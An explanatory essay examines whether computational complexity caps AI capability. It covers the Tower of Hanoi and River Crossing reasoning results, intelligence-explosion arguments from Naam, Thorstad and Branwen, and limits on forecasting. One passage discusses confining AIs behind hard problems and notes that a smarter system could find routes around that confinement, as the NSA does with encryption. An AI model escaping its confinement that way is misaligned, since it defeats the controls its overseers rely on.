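| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 moves, so 255 for eight disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers on a single row | (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so 15 for three of each |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 crossings for three pairs in a boat for two |
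| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks in as few moves as possible | Depends on the arrangement |

All the reasoning models became less accurate as the puzzles grew, and then their accuracy collapsed to nearly zero at a size that varied with the model and the puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost never with eight or more. It failed at River Crossing with three pairs, often around the fourth move. Giving the models a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help.

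These puzzles have little to do with NP-hardness, apart from Blocks World, where finding the shortest solution is NP-hard in general. The Tower of Hanoi has long solutions, but a few lines of code generate every move. In River Crossing with three pairs, each of the six people and the boat can be on either bank, so there are 2^7 = 128 arrangements, which a program can search quickly. P ≠ NP is therefore no excuse for failing these puzzles, and the failures are not evidence that complexity blocks human-level AI.

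Shojaee and colleagues describe the collapse as a sign of fundamental barriers to general reasoning. A small, constant error rate per move would produce much the same curve. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, it completes 31 moves without a mistake 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves about once in 30,000 attempts. A constant error rate can't be the whole explanation, since Claude made its first mistake within 50 moves in a 12-disk puzzle but after more than 100 in a 10-disk one. It also doesn't explain why a model would fail at an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such puzzles with more than two pairs may be rare on the web, so the models had seldom seen them.

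*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Claude Opus according to its human author, argues that the experiment mistook limits on how much the models could write for limits on their reasoning. The models had to write out every move, and some may have stopped because they recognized that the answer would be too long. Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The comment adds that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty, and recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a program that prints the moves.

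These objections explain some of the failures on large puzzles, but not those on small ones. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens allow 6,400 moves. That is too few for 13 disks, which need 8,191, but ample for eight, unless the model writes out the whole solution many times in its reasoning. River Crossing with three pairs does have a solution. Writing a program that prints the moves would show that a model can reproduce the method, but thousands of textbooks contain that method, and Shojaee and colleagues found that giving it to models didn't help.

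Retests gave mixed results. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked models for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and the models still ran into trouble at around eight disks. But when the researchers used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models easily solved ones with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles that large need a boat that holds at least four, which lets the travellers repeat a simple pattern however many there are. A puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two is far smaller but more constrained.

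In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They supplied the method, gave each move to a fresh run of a small language model, and had several runs vote on it. Voting works well here because the runs rarely make the same mistake on the same move. The result is good evidence that the collapse, at least for the Tower of Hanoi, was a problem of reliability over many steps, and that engineers can fix it without a better model. The experiment doesn't show whether the model could have organized the work this way by itself.

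Many people responded to Apple's paper by pointing out that humans also fail at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. In *A knockout blow for LLMs?* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, agreed that many people would fail, but said that this is why we invented computers. He argued that AGI should combine human adaptability with machine reliability, and that nobody wants a system that forgets to carry the one in a sum just because people sometimes do.

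This description of what people want from AI is hard to dispute, but it doesn't refute the reply from human limits, because it replaces the human standard with a higher one. A system that could do everything people do, and made mistakes in long sums as often as they do, would still be human-level, though disappointing.

### Equal averages, different failures

People and AI systems often fail on different problems, although those who replied to Apple's paper assumed that they fail on the same ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, which few people would manage in their heads, but fail at a river crossing puzzle that most adults could probably solve after a few mistakes. It is unclear whether a system that fails as often as people do, but on different problems, counts as human-level.

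Suppose a person and a machine each attempt 100 tasks, of which 80 are routine and 20 are hard.

| | Routine tasks right (of 80) | Hard tasks right (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 79 | 5 | 84 |
| Machine | 66 | 18 | 84 |

One answer is that the machine is human-level because it gets as many tasks right as the person does. People's abilities are uneven too, and we still call a brilliant mathematician intelligent if she keeps losing her keys. Requiring a machine to fail exactly where people do would also be perverse, since it would count the 18 hard tasks it got right against it. Failing on different tasks can even be an advantage. If the person did the routine tasks and the machine did the hard ones, together they would get 97 right, whereas a machine that failed on the same tasks as the person would add nothing.

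The opposite answer is that the totals are equal only because of the particular mix of routine and hard tasks. With 95 routine tasks and five hard ones, the person would get about 95 right and the machine 83. With 50 of each, the person would get 62 right and the machine 86. Most real work is closer to the first mix, and much of it consists of steps that all have to be right. If mistakes are independent, the person would finish a job of ten routine steps without a mistake about 88% of the time, and the machine about 15%.

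Failures on easy tasks are also harder to guard against. A manager knows roughly which tasks a new employee is likely to get wrong and checks those. With a machine that fails unpredictably on routine tasks, the manager has to check everything, which may take as long as doing the work. If a company replaces a thousand employees with copies of one system, all the copies may make the same mistake on the same case.

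The second answer fits the usual definition of human-level AI better. A system that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks has to match them on routine tasks as well as on the total, and 66 out of 80 doesn't match 79. Deciding how finely to divide the range is harder. No two people would be at the same level if every instance counted separately, but with all tasks counted together, a system that was excellent at arithmetic might make up for being unable to hold a conversation. A reasonable test would compare people and machines on each kind of task that people recognize as one skill, such as planning a trip or checking a contract, and would score easy and hard cases separately.

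## Whether the reply extends to systems above the human level

The reply from human limits relies on people as an example, and nobody can point to a similar example well above the human level. The commenter who told Squark that people aren't magic wands conceded this, and thought a strongly superhuman AI would be much more like a magic wand.

The human example also covers some systems more capable than a single person. A machine that thought exactly like a competent engineer, but a thousand times faster, would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours, and a thousand copies of it could staff a laboratory. Both would be superhuman in a useful sense without needing any ability that people lack. But the example doesn't show whether a machine could do tasks that no group of people could do in any reasonable time, so either conclusion would need a separate argument.

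People who expect computational complexity to limit systems above the human level may mean that no system can solve every instance of a hard problem, that no system can do certain tasks, or that no system can do much better than people. These claims need very different evidence. Someone could accept that no system can do certain tasks and still expect machines to far outperform people at everything else.

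### Tasks that defeat every system

If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence can't solve every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly. This doesn't usefully limit its performance, though, since it might still solve the satisfiability problem for every formula anyone has ever written down.

Ciphers are a better example of a limit, since no system could find the key to a sound one in any reasonable time. Keith Adams, who helped to start Facebook's AI research laboratory, thinks limits like this should calm fears about superintelligence. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an opinion essay on the website of the investment firm Pebblebed, he argues that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence because it has no technical definition. Hardness has one, and it limits every solver, however smart. He suggests that engineers could use hard problems to confine AIs, as cryptographers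 use them to keep out attackers, and he expects AIs to run into many hard problems even if nobody sets them deliberately.

He is probably right about sound ciphers, though this depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. It can also depend on the attacker's computer. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, which would break some widely used ciphers but, as far as anyone knows, not all of them. The one-time pad needs no such assumptions. Without the key, every message of the right length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so no attacker, however intelligent, can work out which one was sent.

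A task that no system can solve can still be a poor barrier, because a system may reach the same goal another way. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency gets around encryption without solving the underlying mathematical problem, drawing largely on documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The agency's methods include tampering with computers in the post, exploiting bugs in software and obtaining keys through hacking or legal orders. A more intelligent system would presumably be better at finding such routes, so Adams's proposal would work only if engineers also closed them off.

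### Naam's argument from the difficulty of design

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could therefore design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist, argued in 2014 that such an explosion was very unlikely, because each improvement would be harder to make than the last.

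Naam compared designing intelligence to modelling molecules in chemistry. Exact modelling is infeasible beyond a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take time that grows as N², where N is the size of the system. If designing intelligence were also an N² problem, he wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

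Naam's 70% is √2/2, or about 0.71. If difficulty grows as N², a designer who can do twice as much work can handle a problem √2, or about 1.41, times as large. Naam in effect divided this 1.41 by the AI's own intelligence of 2. But the team, with an intelligence of 1, had already built an AI with an intelligence of 2, so a designer twice as capable should reach 2√2, or about 2.83. The 70% figure is also implausible because, as *Complexity no Bar to AI* observes, an AI could produce a successor 100% as intelligent by copying itself.

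Naam corrected the mistake in the updated version of *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. There, the AI's successor is 40% more intelligent than the AI, the next gain is 19%, and later gains keep shrinking. His figures follow from the rule that a designer of intelligence x can build an AI of intelligence 2√x.

| Designer | Designer's intelligence | Successor's intelligence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
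| Human team | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| First AI | 2 | 2.83 | 41% |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.36 | 19% |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 3.67 | 9% |

The sequence approaches 4, because 2√4 = 4. This limit is twice the first AI's intelligence, so Naam describes an overall doubling and no takeoff.

This ceiling comes from giving every generation the same time and the same number of machines. It has little to do with computational complexity, since an N² problem is in P and theorists would call it easy. Under Naam's rule, an AI of intelligence 4 working alone can't build one of intelligence 8 in one round, because that takes 8² = 64 units of work and it can do only 16. Four copies could do it, if the work divides neatly. The rule also makes each AI start from scratch. If it could build on the previous design and do only the extra work, going from 4 to 5 would take 25 − 16 = 9 units, a little over half a round. Intelligence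 would then rise without a ceiling, but only by roughly 2 per round, so there would be no explosion.

Nobody knows whether the exponent is 2, and chemistry is weak evidence about the design of minds. *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014) compares the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

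Naam's other example, Intel, is more informative. Intel uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help design the next ones. This loop has helped keep computing power doubling at a roughly constant rate. It is a real case of self-improvement without an explosion, although people still did the parts of the work that better chips couldn't speed up.

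### Diminishing returns to research

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) makes a more careful case with evidence from economics. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s.

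Computer chips show the same decline. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose about eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that many forecasters think the number of transistors on a chip will soon stop doubling every two years, or already has. But doubling at that rate for 43 years multiplies the number by about three million. Progress stayed exponential despite steeply diminishing returns because the industry kept adding people and money. Whether AI could do the same depends on how much extra research effort each improvement in AI supplies.

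Thorstad also gives bottlenecks as a reason for doubt. If nobody can speed up a step that takes a tenth of an algorithm's running time, improving everything else can make the algorithm at most ten times faster. Experiments that take months could slow AI research in the same way, however quickly the AI thinks between them.

He also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the technology behind it. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of his paper, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and the prediction of weather and oil reserves. Another summary cites Thompson and colleagues (2022) for this claim.

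Whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale, though. In chess, a rating lead of 400 points means an expected score ten times the opponent's, and 800 points means a hundred times. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points, the rating rises in a straight line, but the ratio of the program's expected score to a fixed opponent's roughly triples each time. For weather, the natural scale is the number of days ahead that a forecast is useful, and gains on that scale are slow.

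Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad is right that such claims need very good evidence. But he concedes that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge, so his argument does not rule out AI somewhat above the human level, or AI that gets far above it slowly.

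Economists summarize this dispute with one number, r, which measures the returns to research. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* explains that doubling the inputs multiplies the output by 2^r. Progress can feed on itself and accelerate without limit only if r is above 1, while Naam's N² assumption amounts to r = 1/2. Even accelerating growth need not look like Bostrom's model. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord describes growth that is faster than exponential but never approaches infinity at a particular date.

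The evidence from AI companies is mixed. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September 2026, Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He cites OpenAI's own records, in which its models completed only 86% of research tasks without help, even though each task would take a person less than 15 minutes. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration in AI progress at Anthropic, though it relies on data that outsiders can't check. Theorems about NP-hard problems can't settle whether Naam or METR is closer to the truth, because they don't give the returns to research.

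### The argument in eight steps

*Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the steps between hard problems and a weak superintelligence. Branwen's version goes roughly like this:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are in hard classes, such as NP-hard problems.
2. Agents can solve tasks in these classes only when the instances are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger instances than other agents can.
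4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.
6. So even if an AI became the best agent, it would have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, all AIs together do too.
8. So AI will have only small long-term consequences.

Branwen accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five steps doubtful or false.

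Branwen disputes step 1 with the familiar points about worst cases and approximate answers, and adds that agents can change the task. A warehouse robot may navigate worse than a person, but the owner can put barcodes on the floor so that the robot can always determine its location. The theorems don't cover this option because they take the problem as given.

Branwen challenges step 2 by citing a planning program that Jussi Rintanen described in 2012. One satellite-scheduling task became a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses, and the program found a plan in 14.5 seconds without undoing any choices. Rintanen calls such cases extreme, and they come from standard test problems, but they are still counterexamples to step 2.

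The reply to step 3 is that complexity classes leave out constant factors. Better code and specialised chips can make a program thousands of times faster, and a powerful agent can also acquire more computers. These improvements help a lot with some methods, but with exhaustive search they increase the size of problem that can be solved so little that "slightly larger" is a fair description.

Steps 4 and 5 fail most clearly where agents compete. Suppose a delivery company spends half its revenue on driving and keeps 4% as profit. If it makes its routes 2% shorter, it saves 1% of its revenue, and its profit rises by a quarter. Small advantages can also accumulate. Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was about 2882, and the program Komodo was rated about 3358 in 2016. That gap gives Komodo an expected score of 94% in a single game. If we ignore draws, it would win a five-game match about 99.8%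 of the time. Some rewards are only proportional to the improvement. For example, a family that plans a 2% shorter driving holiday saves 2% of the petrol.

Step 7 doesn't account for the number of AIs. Training a human Go champion takes more than 15 years, but anyone with the program can copy AlphaZero to another computer. Billions of copies of a human-level system could transform the world even if none could solve larger instances than a person can.

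Branwen concludes that complexity classes offer little guidance about what AIs can do. That is correct about the classes alone, but a growth rate still helps estimate how much an agent would gain from more hardware.

### What a billion times more computing buys

The table shows how much larger an instance a method can handle in the same time with a billion times more computing power. It leaves out the slower-growing factors in the running times.

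| Steps the method needs | Gain from a billion times more computing |
|---|---|
| 2^n | 30 more variables |
| 1.307^n | 77 more variables |
| n³ | 1,000 times the size |
| n² | About 31,600 times the size |

The figures come from 2^30 ≈ 1.07 billion and 31,600² ≈ 1 billion. After the billionfold upgrade, an exhaustive search that could handle 60 variables would handle 90, while an n² method that could handle 1,000 items would handle more than 31 million. The small gain for exhaustive search is a reason to doubt that hardware alone will produce superintelligence, but the large gain for the n² method shows that complexity doesn't always cancel out better hardware.

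Neither figure measures the gain from a better method. Cutting the running time from 2^n to 1.307^n lets the same computer handle about 259 variables in the time it used to take for 100. Exhaustive search would need a computer about 10^48 times faster to do the same.

Even that comparison covers only worst-case guarantees. A better heuristic avoids a long search on some instances, and the gain depends on which instances those are. On Rintanen's satellite problem, good heuristics reduced a search through some 2^20,000,000 possible assignments to a few seconds. No heuristic gives a useful speedup on a sound cipher. Both problems translate into 3-SAT, so we can't predict from their complexity class how much a heuristic will help.

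The table also measures instance size, which may not be what matters. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a billion times more computing lets an exhaustive search look only about six half-moves further. But a player who could reliably see six half-moves further than an otherwise equal opponent would usually win.

### The room above human performance

Complexity theory can't show that people are close to the best possible performance, because its theorems aren't about people. The evidence has to come from particular tasks, by comparing people's answers with the best possible ones, or at least with those of the best available system.

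Some tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. Even a perfect system could shorten the 24-city tours in Yan and colleagues' experiment by only about a tenth on average. Go leaves much more room. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites an analysis in which professional players gave away about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning with each move, which adds up to a lot over a game of a hundred or more moves per side. AI's recent results in mathematics suggest considerable room there too. Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming, also expects narrow superintelligence in subjects where a computer can check the answers.

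Some researchers think these subjects are exceptional. In a July 2026 post on his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares improving intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, there is little left to improve. Chollet doesn't think individual people have reached that point, but he thinks they can use tools to make up for most of their other disadvantages, such as limited memory. This is a conjecture, and Chollet doesn't measure how close people are to the limit.

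Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that on many important tasks, most of the remaining error comes from chance and people are already close to the best possible performance. They make the testable prediction that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections.

This kind of limit is real. If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, nobody can predict it correctly more than 70% of the time in the long run. Chaotic systems, in which tiny differences grow quickly, impose a similar limit. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every day. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely then extends the useful forecast by only about ten days, and more computation on the same measurements can't extend it past the point where their errors make it useless. In both cases the predictor lacks information,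 so the limit would remain even if P = NP.

How much a machine can improve on human forecasters depends on how close they already are to such limits. If the limit is 70%, as with the biased coin, a machine can gain at most one percentage point over people who are right 69% of the time, but fifteen over people who are right 55% of the time. Nobody knows the limit for elections, so the only way to test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is to have people and machines forecast the same events over many years.

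Smith takes the possibility of a ceiling seriously but doubts that it would prevent large effects. Machines can process far more data at once than people can, and he thinks they may find regularities too complicated for anyone to state or explain, as language models seem to have done with grammar and style. If so, machines would have the most room to surpass people in subjects where people have made so little progress that they can't tell how much remains to be found. Even on tasks where no machine can beat the best person, companies can run as many copies of a system as they can afford. A million copies of a forecasting system, each no better than the best human forecaster, could study questions that no expert has had time for.
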